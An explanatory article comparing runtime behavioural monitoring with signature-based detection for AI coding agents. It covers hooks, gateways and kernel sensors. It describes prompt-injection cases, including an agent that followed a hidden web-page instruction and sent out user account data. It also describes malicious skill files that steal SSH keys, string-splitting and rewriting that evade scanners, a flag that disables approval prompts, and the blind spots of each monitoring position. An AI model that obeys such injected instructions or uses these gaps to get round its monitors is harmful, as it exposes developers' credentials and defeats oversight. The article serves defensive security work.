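# Runtime behavioural monitoring of AI agent tool use compared with signature-based detection

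## What happens on a machine when an AI agent uses a tool?

Runtime behavioural monitoring is a computer security method in which software watches what a program does as it runs (which other programs it starts, which files it opens, where it connects) and raises an alert or stops the action when the pattern looks like misuse. Signature-based detection, the older method, searches for artefacts already identified as bad, such as a particular file or web domain. Security teams used both against malware and human intruders long before AI coding agents existed. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI take a request in ordinary language, then run commands, edit files and open network connections, either on a developer's computer or on the machines that build and test software automatically. Both methods rely on the traces this activity leaves, which the agent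 produces in a fairly simple loop.

### The model, the harness and the loop

A language model produces text, usually in a provider's data centre, and cannot itself open a file on somebody's laptop. A second program on the laptop, called the harness, does that. Anthropic calls Claude Code a harness, meaning the layer around the model that supplies tools and manages the model's input. "Agent" normally refers to the model and harness together.

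The link between them is the tool call, a structured request that the model writes and the harness carries out. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows one from OpenAI's agent. It is a short data record containing the name of a tool ("shell"), the command to run (`cat README.md`, which prints a file), the directory to run it in, and an identifier. The harness runs the command and writes a second record with the same identifier and the command's output. After each call, it adds both records to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model therefore has only the information about the machine that the harness has put into the conversation.

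Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a single request. A developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The harness sends this to the model with a list of the available tools, and the model responds with a call to run `npm test`, the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests. The harness starts a shell (the program that executes typed commands), three tests fail, and the harness returns the output to the model. The model then requests to read `auth.ts` and its test file, and the harness returns the contents of both. In its third response, the model requests an edit to `auth.ts` and another run of `npm test`. This time all the tests pass. The model's fourth response is a sentence reporting the fix, and the loop ends because the response contains no tool call.

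Nobody wrote this sequence in advance. If the first test run had failed because a package was missing, the next call might well have been a command to install it, which would have downloaded a good deal of unfamiliar code from the internet and run it on the machine. Longer jobs chain together dozens of calls, according to Anthropic, and Bolin says there can be hundreds.

Developers can also add tools that the harness does not include. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for listing and calling tools. The protocol's documentation gives examples of servers that query databases, manage code on GitHub and send Slack messages. The model requests these tools much as it requests a shell command, but the work happens in the server's own process, which may run on the developer's machine or on another one.

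### Five loops in ten seconds

In *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, Hernández and Lo Prete (2026) recorded the loop by running the three agents named above on machines with a kernel sensor. Both work for Sysdig, a company that sells runtime security software. The kernel is the core of the operating system. To open a file, start another program or use the network, a program has to send the kernel a request through a system call, and the sensor can log these requests.

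In one captured session, the agent went through the loop five times in ten seconds. On each pass, the harness started a fresh shell, the shell ran one command and exited, and the harness contacted the model's servers before starting the next shell. The developer saw a single reply, while the sensor logged 64 `execve` events (the Linux system call that launches a program), several encrypted outbound connections, and a tree of processes several levels deep.

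The five commands led to sixty-four launches, almost thirteen each, because commands start other commands. `npm test` launches npm, which typically launches another shell, which launches the test runner, and the test runner may split its work among further processes. Each process has a parent, and the chain of parents (the process ancestry) leads back through the shell to the harness. A monitor can follow this chain to work out that the agent, rather than the developer typing in another window, started a given program.

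These figures come from one session, and Hernández and Lo Prete do not name the agent or the task, so the figures give only a sense of scale. Also, not every tool call launches a program. Microsoft researchers examined the version of Claude Code that runs in automated GitHub workflows and found that when the model requests a file through the Read tool, the harness opens the file inside its own process. A count of program launches would not include that read.

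### The user's permissions

An operating system controls what a process may do largely through the user account it runs under. The harness runs under the developer's account, and the shells it opens normally do too. Hernández and Lo Prete describe agents as typically having the full permissions of whoever started them. Agent makers say the same. Anthropic tells users that Claude Code can run any command they could run themselves, and Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex has the permissions of a real user by default.

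The makers then add restrictions, which differ between products. Codex runs its shell commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. According to Wiesen, Codex can by default read files almost anywhere but write only inside the project directory, and it has no internet access unless the user allows it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives the same default for the network. Claude Code also has a sandbox, but Anthropic ships it switched off. When on, it covers only shell commands. File tools, MCP servers and hooks, the points at which the harness calls an outside program before or after an action, all work outside it. Codex's sandbox also excludes MCP tools, which Bolin describes as responsible for their own guardrails.

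Both sandboxes restrict writing more than reading. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read the entire computer by default, except for certain denied directories. Strict limits on reading would protect passwords and keys from theft better than strict limits on writing, but a thief also has to get the data off the machine, which the network restrictions help prevent.

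The harness can also ask the developer before it acts. This works less well than it sounds because people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve, a problem Anthropic acknowledges and calls approval fatigue. Anthropic says recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in a mode where a separate classifier model reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of interrupting the developer. Each of the three agents also has launch options, meant for trusted automated jobs, that disable safety controls.

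Hernández and Lo Prete object to relying on any of these controls because they run inside the agent's own process and are enforced by its own code, so an attacker who has manipulated the agent may get it to turn them off. The objection is fair for approval prompts but weaker for a sandbox like Codex's, where the operating system imposes the limits and every descendant process inherits them, though the sandbox still has to be left on.

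### What there is to steal

A developer's home directory tends to accumulate credentials. SSH keys, which give access to other computers, sit in a standard folder. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex also keep access tokens, session data and settings in `~/.claude/`, `~/.gemini/` and `~/.codex/`, and Hernández and Lo Prete point out that any process running under the same user can read them. A stolen token gives access to the victim's account with the model provider, to past conversations and sometimes to billing. The conversations may also be worth stealing. Claude Code saves each message, tool call and result as plain text, so if the agent once read a file with a password in it, the saved conversation may contain a copy.

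The other place where agents work is the CI/CD runner. CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) is the practice of building, testing and releasing software automatically whenever the code changes, and the runner is the machine, often a temporary one, that executes those jobs. According to Microsoft, a GitHub runner may receive the project's code, a token for acting on GitHub, cloud credentials, keys for outside services, and tokens for publishing packages, depending on its configuration. A publishing token is the most valuable of these to an attacker, because whoever holds it can release a doctored version of the software to everyone who installs the next update.

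### Routes to misuse

An attack vector is the route by which an attacker gains influence, such as a poisoned package or an instruction hidden in a file. Prompt injection is the vector specific to language models, in which the model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction.

The loop makes this possible because the harness adds the developer's request, file contents, error messages and web pages to the same conversation, which the model receives as one sequence of text. Codex does label messages with roles, such as "developer" or "user", but in Bolin's description a role indicates how much weight the content should have, which doesn't prevent the model from following instructions in a file or web page. Hernández and Lo Prete treat the weakness as a property of current language models in general, not a bug in one product. Microsoft found a simple case in a public repository, where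 somebody had placed instructions inside an HTML comment in a GitHub issue (a bug report or request that almost anyone can file on a public project). A browser does not display such comments, but the model reads them as part of the raw text.

Prompt injection is one of several ways for an agent's tools to end up doing harm:

- Instructions hidden in a code comment, an error message or a package's documentation can redirect the agent to the attacker's task.
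- A malicious package can run its own code when the agent installs it or builds a project that uses it, without the model having read a word of that code.
- A hostile MCP server can put injected instructions into its replies or, if it runs locally, act directly, as in the startup command in Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* that sends the user's SSH key to an outside address.
- Malware already on the machine can launch an installed agent for its own purposes, or alter a command shortcut so that the agent starts with its safety controls off.
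- An agent can exceed its task with no attacker involved, and OpenAI warns that Codex in full access mode might take destructive actions unintentionally.

### Endpoint detection and its two kinds of error

Many organisations already have software that records this sort of activity. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software that runs on each computer (the "endpoint"). It logs events such as program launches, file changes and network connections, and flags or blocks suspicious ones. Most products send their logs to a central service where analysts can examine events from all of an organisation's machines, and many can kill a process or disconnect a computer from the network.

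An EDR product will generally register the shells that a harness opens, since to the operating system they are ordinary processes, but interpreting them is harder. A shell that opens, reads a configuration file, downloads something and exits two seconds later is common in break-ins, but a coding agent does the same when it installs a missing package. Hernández and Lo Prete attribute the difficulty to the source of the behaviour. A conventional program's code limits what the program can do, so an analyst can form some idea of what is normal for it. An agent's behaviour depends on its prompt, which changes with every request, and in this respect the agent is closer to a person at a keyboard.

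A monitor can then go wrong in two ways. A false positive is an alert about something harmless. For example, the agent runs `npm test`, the test runner opens a network connection, and a security analyst spends twenty minutes tracing the alert to a test. A false negative is misuse that raises no alert, such as an agent following a hidden instruction to read an SSH key and send it away. Reducing one often increases the other. A rule that flags every read of a cloud credentials file will catch the theft of that file, but it will also raise an alert whenever a developer asks the agent to repair a broken cloud login. Exempting the agent from the rule would stop those false positives, but it would also suppress the alert when an injected instruction makes the agent read the file.

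## How does behavioural detection differ from signature-based detection?

The usual contrast between the two methods merges two separate questions. A detector may observe an artefact, such as a file, a domain name or a piece of text, or it may observe an action, such as a program launch, a file read or a network connection. Whichever it observes, it then needs some way to decide that the thing is bad. It can look for a match with something already known to be bad. It can measure how far the thing departs from a baseline, meaning a record of usual activity. Or it can ask a person or a language model to judge what the thing is for. Combining the two questions gives six cells:

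| | Matches something known to be bad | Departs from a baseline | Judged by its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact | A downloaded file has the same hash as a known password stealer | A package's new release has an install script, which no earlier release had | A language model reads a file of instructions and decides that its "validation" step is a pretext for uploading data |
| Action | A program other than `ssh` opens a private SSH key | A mail server makes a sequence of system calls that it never made in normal use | A language model decides that reading cloud credentials has nothing to do with the task "fix the page layout" |

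Signature-based detection is the top left cell. "Behavioural detection" covers the whole bottom row, so two products sold as behavioural detection may have little in common. Claims such as "signatures are precise" or "behavioural monitoring catches new attacks" tend to be true of one cell and doubtful for the cells next to it.

### Four kinds of signature

A file hash is a short, fixed-length string computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and different files almost never do. The detector computes the hash of each new file and looks it up in a list of hashes of known malware. A match almost certainly means that the file is a copy of that malware, but changing even one byte of a copy gives it an entirely different hash.

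A domain blocklist does much the same for network traffic. The detector checks whether the domain a program tries to reach is on a list of domains that attackers have used. An attacker can evade the list by registering a new domain, or by putting the malicious file on a site like GitHub, which few software companies could block without disrupting their own work.

A vulnerable-version list contains software packages and their versions with known flaws. A match here is weaker evidence because it shows only that the package has a flaw. Attackers may not have exploited the flaw, and the program may never use the faulty part.

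Text patterns are the loosest kind of signature. A pattern is usually a regular expression, a formula that describes a set of strings, and the detector searches files for any string that matches. In *SkillGate*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they built for skill files. A skill file is a document of instructions, often with scripts attached, that a user installs so that an agent can handle a particular kind of task. The scanner looks for `.aws/credentials` (the file where Amazon's cloud tools keep their keys), commands that decode disguised text and run the result, `curl` commands that upload a local file, and clusters of invisible characters that might conceal a message. It has 530 patterns, most of them derived from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

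### What signatures do well

Signature-based systems handle high volumes of network traffic efficiently, according to TechTarget, and they also scan agent skill files quickly. Kang Yang and colleagues (2026) timed several skill scanners in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*. The pattern scanner of ClawHub, a public catalogue of skills, took 0.05 seconds per skill, while every scanner that used a language model took more than 20 seconds on average.

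An analyst can also see why a signature raised an alert, because the detector can display the list entry or line of text that matched. Checking the same file against the same list gives the same result every time. By contrast, when Kang Yang and colleagues ran one scanner based on a language model three times on the same skills with the same settings, it changed its verdict on 64.3% of them.

### Where they fail

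Someone must have seen an attack, or something close to it, before anyone can write a signature for it. According to TechTarget, attackers responded by altering their malware so that it no longer matched the signatures, or by encrypting their network traffic so that the detector could not read it.

With agents, rewording an attack may be enough to evade signatures, because instructions to a language model can be written in ordinary English, which has many ways to ask for the same thing. One dataset in the skill-hub study expresses its malicious behaviour in natural language. Two scanners caught 7.5% and 11.8% of its malicious skills using patterns alone, and 96.8% and 64.5% respectively with a language model added.

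Lan and Xiao (2026), in *Runtime Skill Audit*, tested detection against an attacker that adapts. The attacker, an automated system, rewrote each of 20 malicious skills, keeping the harmful purpose but moving sensitive logic into other files and replacing suspicious phrases with bland operational language. Static scanners, which examine files without running them, scored the variants, and the attacker built each new round on whichever variant looked most innocent. Two static scanners had caught all 20 originals. One caught none after the first round of rewriting, and the other caught none after the second. Lan and Xiao's own method, which runs the skill and examines what happens, still caught 19 or 20 in every round. The comparison somewhat favours their method, since the attacker selected variants to fool only the static scanners.

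Signature scans also can't match harmful code that is stored outside the scanned file. One skill in the hub study, supposedly for recovering lost Bitcoin, tells Mac users to copy a script from a web page and paste it into the Terminal. It tells Windows users to download a password-protected archive. The attacker can change the harmful code after the scan.

### The baseline, from users to programs

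Signatures came from antivirus developers, who scanned files for traces of known malware. The main alternative dates from the 1980s, when Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) proposed searching for break-ins in a computer's records of its users' activity. Her premise was that exploiting a weakness in a system requires using it abnormally, so a program that builds statistical profiles of normal use should be able to detect the abnormal use. The model did not depend on a particular type of computer, weakness or intrusion.

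In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues applied behavioural detection to programs, whereas most earlier work had profiled users. They distinguished misuse detection, which searches for known patterns of intrusion, from anomaly detection, which relies only on intrusions making the system behave unusually. Their method was a form of anomaly detection that recorded only the order of a program's system calls.

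Suppose a normal run of a program consists of eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. For each call, the method records which calls come one, two and three places after it. A later run is identical except that the fourth call is open instead of mmap. Four pairs in the new run are missing from the record, including an open followed immediately by another open. A run of eight calls contains 18 pairs at these distances, so the mismatch is 4 out of 18, or 22%.

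In the real experiment, Forrest and colleagues sent 112 varied test messages to sendmail, a mail server program. These produced over 1.5 million system calls, but with a six-call window the record of normal behaviour had only about 1,500 entries. They then attacked sendmail. With an eleven-call window, an attack that gives a local user full control of the machine produced 5.2% mismatches, and four runs of a second attack, which overloads sendmail through its logging, produced between 1.7% and 5.3%. A third attack produced 0.3%. They also set up two mail accounts that forwarded everything to each other, which is a nuisance but not an attack, and got 2.3%. This was a higher rate than the third attack produced, and higher than one run of the second. The overview *Cybersecurity data science* lists this as the drawback of anomaly detection in general, since an anomaly is not always an intrusion.

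Forrest and colleagues chose programs with full system privileges, such as sendmail, partly because they do a limited range of things and their behaviour changes little from month to month, whereas a coding agent runs whatever the task calls for. Their method also ignored the arguments of each system call, so it could not have distinguished a program that opened a README file from one that opened an SSH key in the same way. They expected to miss an intruder who had obtained another user's account. An agent that follows an injected instruction resembles that intruder because it works under the developer's account with the developer's usual programs. Later systems record more than the order of calls, but whether anyone can build a useful baseline for an agent is a separate question.

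### One credential theft, two detectors

Rui Yang and colleagues describe a malicious skill that a developer might install under a name like "numpy-api-compatibility" (NumPy is a Python library for numerical work). Most of the file is ordinary advice, but the file also tells the agent to run a "health check" before starting. The check reads `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, the developer's private SSH key, and sends it to the attacker's server.

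A signature-based scanner would examine the file before installation. If the attacker published the skill this morning, its hash won't be on any list. The server's domain may also be new, and a list of vulnerable versions doesn't help because the skill doesn't depend on a vulnerable package. Text patterns are more likely to work, because such scanners commonly search for both the path to the key and the upload command. A match on either could stop the theft before anything runs.

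The attacker can respond by removing the strings. `report-brief-sync`, one of the malicious skills that Lan and Xiao studied, is disguised as a tool for tidying reports. Its helper script assembles the path of the agent's own credentials from fragments in a configuration file and builds the receiving server's address from pieces, so neither string appears whole anywhere in the skill. If the numpy skill did the same, a search for the key's path would find nothing.

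A behavioural monitor on the developer's machine does nothing when the skill arrives. Some days later the developer asks for help with NumPy, the harness adds the skill's text to the conversation, and the model makes a tool call to run the health check. The harness starts a shell, the shell starts the script, and the script opens the key. The disguise no longer hides the key's path, because a process must give the kernel a usable path to open a file, however the script put that path together. A rule that raises an alert whenever a process descended from the agent opens a private SSH key would catch both the plain and disguised versions of the skill. The rule needs an exception for the `ssh` program itself, which may read the same key when the agent uploads code to GitHub.

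The monitor can raise an alert only after the script tries to read the key. Unless it blocks that read or the connection that follows, the key may be sent out before an analyst opens the alert. If the developer never asks about NumPy, the skill stays on the machine and the monitor raises no alert. The evidence is also circumstantial. A kernel sensor can record that a process read a key and then opened an encrypted connection, but those two events do not prove that the process sent the key over that connection.

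In practice, evidence gathered at run time can include artefacts as well as behaviour. Lan and Xiao's method runs each skill in an isolated environment, with fake credentials where needed, and a language model then labels the skill from a log of the run. In a test on 100 skills, it caught 44 of the 50 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 4 of the 50 harmless ones. The most accurate of six static scanners caught 35 and wrongly flagged 6. When the method ran `report-brief-sync`, the agent read the helper script, recognised its purpose and refused to execute it. The log contained no network request, but the method still labelled the skill harmful because the log included the script's text.

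### A text pattern applied to an action

Claude Code has a launch flag, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, that switches off its approval prompts. A monitor might have a rule that raises an alert when anybody starts the agent with this flag. The rule is hard to classify as behavioural or signature-based because it observes an action (a program launch, which the kernel sensor records together with the program's arguments) but judges that action by searching the arguments for a stored string. The rule belongs at the bottom left of the table.

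A rule that matches one of Anthropic's command-line flags when a program launches has properties of both methods. Like other behavioural rules, it works regardless of what led to the launch, whether that was an injected instruction, malware or a tampered command shortcut. It also resists some tricks that would defeat a search through files. For example, splitting the flag into pieces in a script does not hide it, because the shell replaces shortcuts and variables with their full text before it asks the kernel to start the program. But the rule is as brittle as any text pattern. It stops matching if Anthropic renames the flag, and if the user can get the same effect from a settings file, the flag never appears in the launch at all.

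The rule also almost never makes a mistake about whether the flag is there, but most of its alerts can still be false alarms, because every trusted automated job that starts the agent with that flag would trigger it. People who call signatures precise often mean only that the match is exact, not that it is strong evidence of misuse.

Rules written for searching logs can also be used to scan documents. SkillGate takes 102 of its patterns from rules in Sigma, a shared format that security teams use mostly for searching computer logs. Somebody has usually run a command that appears in a log, but the same command in a document may be an example, a warning or a quotation.

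### Text patterns on harmless files

Rui Yang and colleagues measured how often scanners flag harmless skills. They used a public collection of 1,500 real skills believed to be harmless and 150 malicious ones that the collection's makers wrote by hand, in eight categories of attack. ClawVet, a scanner with 54 text patterns, flagged 756 of the harmless skills, a false-positive rate of 50.4%. Cisco's skill-scanner, a larger product, flagged 261 (17.4%) when it ran without a language model. SkillGate flagged an average of 17 (1.13%).

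SkillGate's low false-positive rate comes from a language model that reviews its pattern matches. The 530 patterns alone flagged 406 harmless skills (27.1%), a higher rate than Cisco's. When a pattern matches, the language model receives the matched passages with up to 500 characters on either side and classifies them as malicious or harmless. It cleared nearly all of the 406, but also about 20 of the 135 malicious skills that the patterns had found. Most of the remaining false positives contained encoded text in code examples or documentation, and their number varied a good deal over three runs (7, 24 and 20).

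Kang Yang and colleagues, who had no scanner of their own to promote, tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven datasets. Four were open-source detectors that public skill hubs use, and two came from the wider community. They ran the detectors that need a language model with three different models. They also checked the labels on skills collected from real hubs, and in one dataset they could confirm only 95 of the 157 skills labelled malicious.

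The table gives the main results of both tests. If a detector in the hub study uses a language model, its row shows the results for the model it did best with overall.

| Detector | Test | How it judges | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawVet | SkillGate | Patterns | 89.3% | 50.4% |
| Cisco skill-scanner | SkillGate | Patterns | 47.3% | 17.4% |
| SkillGate, first stage only | SkillGate | Patterns | 90.0% | 27.1% |
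| SkillGate | SkillGate | Patterns, then language model | 76.9% | 1.13% |
| ClawHub-Mod | Hub study | Patterns | 7.4% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | Hub study | Patterns | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| Cisco skill-scanner | Hub study | Patterns | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Cisco skill-scanner | Hub study | Patterns and language model | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| NVIDIA skillspector | Hub study | Patterns | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| NVIDIA skillspector | Hub study | Patterns and language model | 94.2% | 22.2% |
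| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | Hub study | Language model | 86.1% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter | Hub study | Language model | 93.0% | 6.3% |

(That two different scanners both have a rate of 50.4% is a coincidence.)

Pattern matching can be precise, but ClawHub-Mod, which flagged no harmless skills, missed 820 of the 886 malicious ones. The three sets of patterns that caught 85% or more of the malicious skills (ClawVet's, skillscan-security's and SkillGate's first stage) also flagged between 27% and just over 50% of the harmless ones. Stricter settings do not solve this, because the same warnings appear for both malicious and harmless skills. For example, skillscan-security's rule for undeclared network access matched 48.3% of the malicious skills and 29.3% of the harmless ones.

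Using a language model does not guarantee a low false-positive rate. skill-vetter flagged 6.3% of the harmless skills with one model and 30.8% with another. Cisco's scanner flagged more harmless skills with a model than without one, because the model can add warnings but cannot remove them.

The two studies also report very different results for Cisco's scanner when a language model assists it. In the SkillGate test, it caught 18% of the malicious skills. The hub study included what appear to be the same 150 malicious files, and the scanner's combined score on that dataset implies that it caught at least 86% of them. The teams used different models and blocking thresholds, which may or may not explain so large a gap. The discrepancy is a reason for caution about SkillGate's margin over its competitors, which its own developers measured. The finding that patterns alone flag a great many harmless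 files is much more reliable, because both teams found it with several scanners.

This seems to hold outside the laboratory too. Kang Yang and colleagues collected audit reports for about 84,500 skills on ClawHub and found that skillspector advised against installing 45.8% of them. Researchers reported in February 2026 that about a fifth of ClawHub's skills were malicious, which would account for less than half of these warnings.

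Both teams tested verdicts on files, and neither measured what a monitor would do while an agent was working. A runtime monitor would avoid some of the errors they found, because those errors came from reading text that nobody had executed. In the hub study, for example, scanners mistook documentation examples for commands, and one mistook an ordinary JavaScript function declaration for an attempt to run hidden code. But the most common cause of false positives was access to credentials, settings or other local data, which accounted for 36% of the warnings that Kang Yang and colleagues examined. About half of those warnings concerned normal dealings with a service. A skill called `clawcall`, which makes phone calls for its user, was blocked because it sends its secret key to ClawCall, the company that issued the key. A kernel sensor monitoring that skill could record a process that reads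 a secret and then connects to an outside address, and it would record the same thing during a theft.

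## Where can an agent's actions be observed, and what does each position miss?

Monitors usually observe an agent's actions in the kernel; in the harness, where every tool call starts; or on the network, where a gateway can intercept requests to remote MCP servers. These positions produce very different records, even of the same action. For example, kernel records may not be enough to distinguish legitimate use of a key from theft, but records from another position might be.

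### Hooks in the harness

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, can call an outside program at 18 points in an agent session. According to Cursor's *Hooks* reference page, a settings file lists which program to run at which event. When the model requests `npm test`, for example, Cursor runs the listed program before opening a shell and passes it a short record of the request. The program returns "allow", "deny" or "ask", and Cursor acts on the result. After the command finishes, Cursor can call the program again with the command's full output and running time.

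Claude Code has a similar system with 33 events, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, and GitHub provides hooks for the command-line version of its Copilot agent.

A hook record contains plenty of context because the harness already holds it. Besides the tool and its arguments, Cursor's records identify the conversation, the model, the project folder and the user's email address. The record made before the agent reads a file also includes the file's text. Because each record comes from the agent's own harness, it is clear which agent was responsible. When a Claude Code subagent (a helper that an agent starts for part of a job) calls a tool, the usual hooks run and the record includes the subagent's identifier.

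The records contain much less about what a command does after it starts. `npm test` produces one record before it runs and one after, regardless of what the tests do. If a test file reads a key and sends it elsewhere, both records may contain no trace of it. According to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026), Sysdig counts about seven processes in the kernel for every action an agent writes to its own log. The figure comes from the launch of a product that records both, but it is plausible, because the session that Hernández and Lo Prete captured had almost thirteen program launches per shell command.

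The vendor also decides which hooks exist and where they run. A reply in an early 2026 forum thread, *Cursor CLI doesn't send all events defined in hooks*, listed only two working hooks in Cursor's command-line version, both for shell commands. By that summer, the command-line version ran the same hooks as the editor. Cursor's cloud agents, which work on remote machines, sometimes begin in a read-only environment where no hooks run.

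### Elastic's hook deployment

Elastic, which sells search and security software, gave hundreds of its developers an agent that could run commands on their laptops, then realised that it had no record of what the agent did. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* (2026) describes how the company built such a record.

Cursor runs the collector, a shell script of about 280 lines, at 13 of its hook events. Each time, the script copies out the fields that analysts are likely to search (the tool, command, file path and MCP server, among others), adds the user and the machine, and appends one line to a log file. Elastic's monitoring software, which was already on every machine, sends the new lines to a central database. An analyst can use a single query to list every machine on which an agent read a `.pem` file, a common format for keys, in the past week.

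The script never blocks anything. Some of its hooks make Cursor wait for an answer, so the script sends its approval first and logs afterwards. If the logging fails, a log entry will be missing from Elastic, but the developer won't notice anything.

Elastic tested the script on one laptop for about six weeks and began the wider rollout in May 2026. Two faults made machines appear monitored when they were not. Cursor read its hook settings only at startup, so the deployment tool reported success on machines that sent no data until somebody restarted the editor. Cursor now reloads these settings automatically, according to its reference page. Cursor also split the script's path at spaces, so it silently failed to run a script stored in a Mac folder with a space in its name.

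In the first two months, nearly 900 users on more than 1,100 machines produced over 13 million events, or roughly 200 per machine per day. There were fewer actions than events, so "tool calls" in the title is slightly imprecise. A single shell command triggers one event before it runs, one after it, and a general event for any successful tool call.

The team found that file reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one. A log of program launches alone would therefore miss most of what an agent does, at least where the harness opens files itself, as Claude Code's does.

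The agents also used more than 300 different MCP servers, 86% of which had only one or two users each. Before the rollout, Elastic's list included only the servers people remembered to mention. These figures cover one software company and one brand of agent, but there are probably many little-used servers that nobody has reviewed wherever developers can add their own.

Elastic lists several limits of its monitoring. A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks or edit the script. On Linux, Elastic distributes the hooks through Cursor's management console, which reaches only company accounts, so an agent running under a personal Cursor login leaves no record. The logs also omit the developer's prompt and the model's reasoning, so an analyst who finds a strange command has to guess its purpose. Elastic attributes this omission to the hooks that vendors choose to expose, but Cursor's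 reference page now lists hooks for both prompts and reasoning. For Cursor at least, the omission is therefore a choice, and it is consistent with Elastic's privacy promises to its staff.

### A gateway in front of the tool servers

A gateway is a program that relays requests between the harness and its MCP servers. The harness sends each request to the gateway's address instead of the server's, and the gateway logs it, can check it against a policy, passes it on and returns the answer. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) classified several dozen controls for agents by position, and gateways were the largest group.

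A gateway's record of a call that passes through it is nearly as informative as a hook's. The request contains the tool's name and arguments, such as `read_file` and a file path, plus any identifying details the harness puts in the headers. Only those details link the call to a particular agent, so the gateway can't distinguish two agents on the same laptop that send identical ones. The record also lacks the conversation that led to the call, unless the harness passes it along.

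A gateway misses everything except requests to the servers behind it. Shell commands and the harness's built-in file tools bypass it. So do many MCP calls, because an MCP server can run on the developer's own machine. The harness starts such a server as a child process and exchanges messages with it through a pipe (a channel between two programs on one computer). An organisation can route these local servers through the gateway too. It can also block all outgoing connections that don't go through the gateway, but this doesn't reveal what the blocked traffic was for.

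The gateway can, however, run on a separate machine. One installation can then serve many developers, and neither they nor their agents can edit its log.

### A kernel sensor

Many kernel sensors on Linux use eBPF, which loads small programs into the running kernel after the kernel verifies that each one will finish and will not corrupt memory. The sensor attaches these programs to chosen system calls. When any process on the machine makes one of those calls, the attached program records the process, its parent, and the file path or network address involved. The sensor works without the agent vendor's cooperation, and it covers a script five levels down the process tree as easily as the harness itself.

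Elastic's account includes a sample hook record for the command `npm test -- --watch=false`, which runs a project's tests once and exits. Its main fields are:

| Field | Value in the hook record |
|---|---|
| Time | 2 June 2026, 09:14:31 UTC |
| User and machine | `adeveloper` on `macbook-dev42` |
| Agent | Cursor, command-line version |
| Session | an identifier beginning `f3b9` |
| Event | `beforeShellExecution` |
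| Tool | Shell |
| Command | `npm test -- --watch=false` |

On a Linux machine, a kernel sensor would log the same command as a series of events, roughly like this sketch with invented process numbers:

| Process | Parent | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 4101 `bash` | 3900 | Starts, with the whole command as an argument |
| 4102 `node` | 4101 | Starts, running npm |
| 4102 `node` | 4101 | Opens `package.json` |
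| 4110 `sh` | 4102 | Starts, with the project's test script as an argument |
| 4111 `node` | 4110 | Starts, running the test runner |
| 4111 `node` | 4110 | Opens `auth.test.ts` |
| 4111 `node` | 4110 | Connects to a database on the same machine |

If process 4111 had opened an SSH key, only the kernel events in the second table would show it, not the hook record. However, nothing in the second table identifies an agent, a session or a task. A developer typing the command by hand would produce the same rows except for process 3900, and a sensor has to establish separately what that process is.

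Kernel events also don't always show whether the agent has read a file. Suppose a developer asks where a function is used, and the agent runs `grep`, a search tool, over the whole project. `grep` opens every file, including one that contains passwords. The kernel event shows that `grep` opened the password file, but not whether any password appeared in the output that went back to the model. *Tether* (2026), a monitor built on system calls, assumes in such cases that the agent has read the secret, and blocks its further actions. The paper describes this as a fundamental limitation of monitoring through system calls. A hook that receives the command's output would show whether it included a password.

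### Recognising the agent

Before a sensor can follow the process tree down from an agent, it has to find the agent among all the other processes on the machine. Hernández and Lo Prete had to solve this separately for each of the three agents they studied, because each runs on a different runtime, the software that executes a program's code:

- Claude Code comes bundled with Bun, which runs JavaScript programs. Its process appears as a Bun executable, at a path that depends on the installation.
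- Gemini CLI is a script that the machine's shared Node.js interpreter runs. Its executable is therefore the same `node` that may be running a web server, a build tool or the tests in the table above.
- Codex is a standalone program written in Rust, with an executable path of its own.

A rule that looks for a process named "claude" or "gemini" would be unreliable, and a rule for `node` would match much of the software on a web developer's laptop. Hernández and Lo Prete concluded that one method for all agents was impractical, so they mapped each agent's installation paths and process ancestry for the various ways of installing it. The map has to be kept up to date, because a new installer or a change of runtime could make an agent unrecognisable. Every agent-specific rule would then stop working without an error message.

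Hooks avoid this problem but have a milder one, because each vendor names its events and fields differently. A collector written for Cursor therefore needs changes before it works with Claude Code. Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon* (2026) describes an open-source tool that converts the records of several agents into one format. Justin D'Souza, who heads the company behind the tool, thinks there is no agreed standard for detection rules yet because the records lack a common format.

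Once a sensor has identified the agent, process ancestry is useful in investigations. In summer 2026, Elastic's analysts investigated suspicious activity on a developer's Mac where Claude Code was in use. One analysis started from the poor reputation of a domain that the agent's process tree had contacted, and another from a cluster of behavioural alerts. The analysts used both to piece together a single sequence of events.

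### Joining intentions to actions

The hook record and the kernel events would be more useful if a monitor could connect them. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attempts this without relying on the harness. It attaches eBPF programs to the encryption library that the harness uses, and copies the model's prompts and replies while they are unencrypted. It also logs kernel events from the agent's process tree at the same time. It uses three clues to link an event to the reply that caused it: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event followed the reply within a fraction of a second, and whether a filename, command or address in the reply reappears in the event. A second language model then checks the combined log for anything suspicious.

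In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a C project. The project's README led to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent followed them, reading the machine's list of user accounts and sending it to another server. The system condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. Monitoring slowed three ordinary tasks by 2.9% on average. However, the test covered only one staged attack and did not establish how often the second model would wrongly flag a harmless agent.

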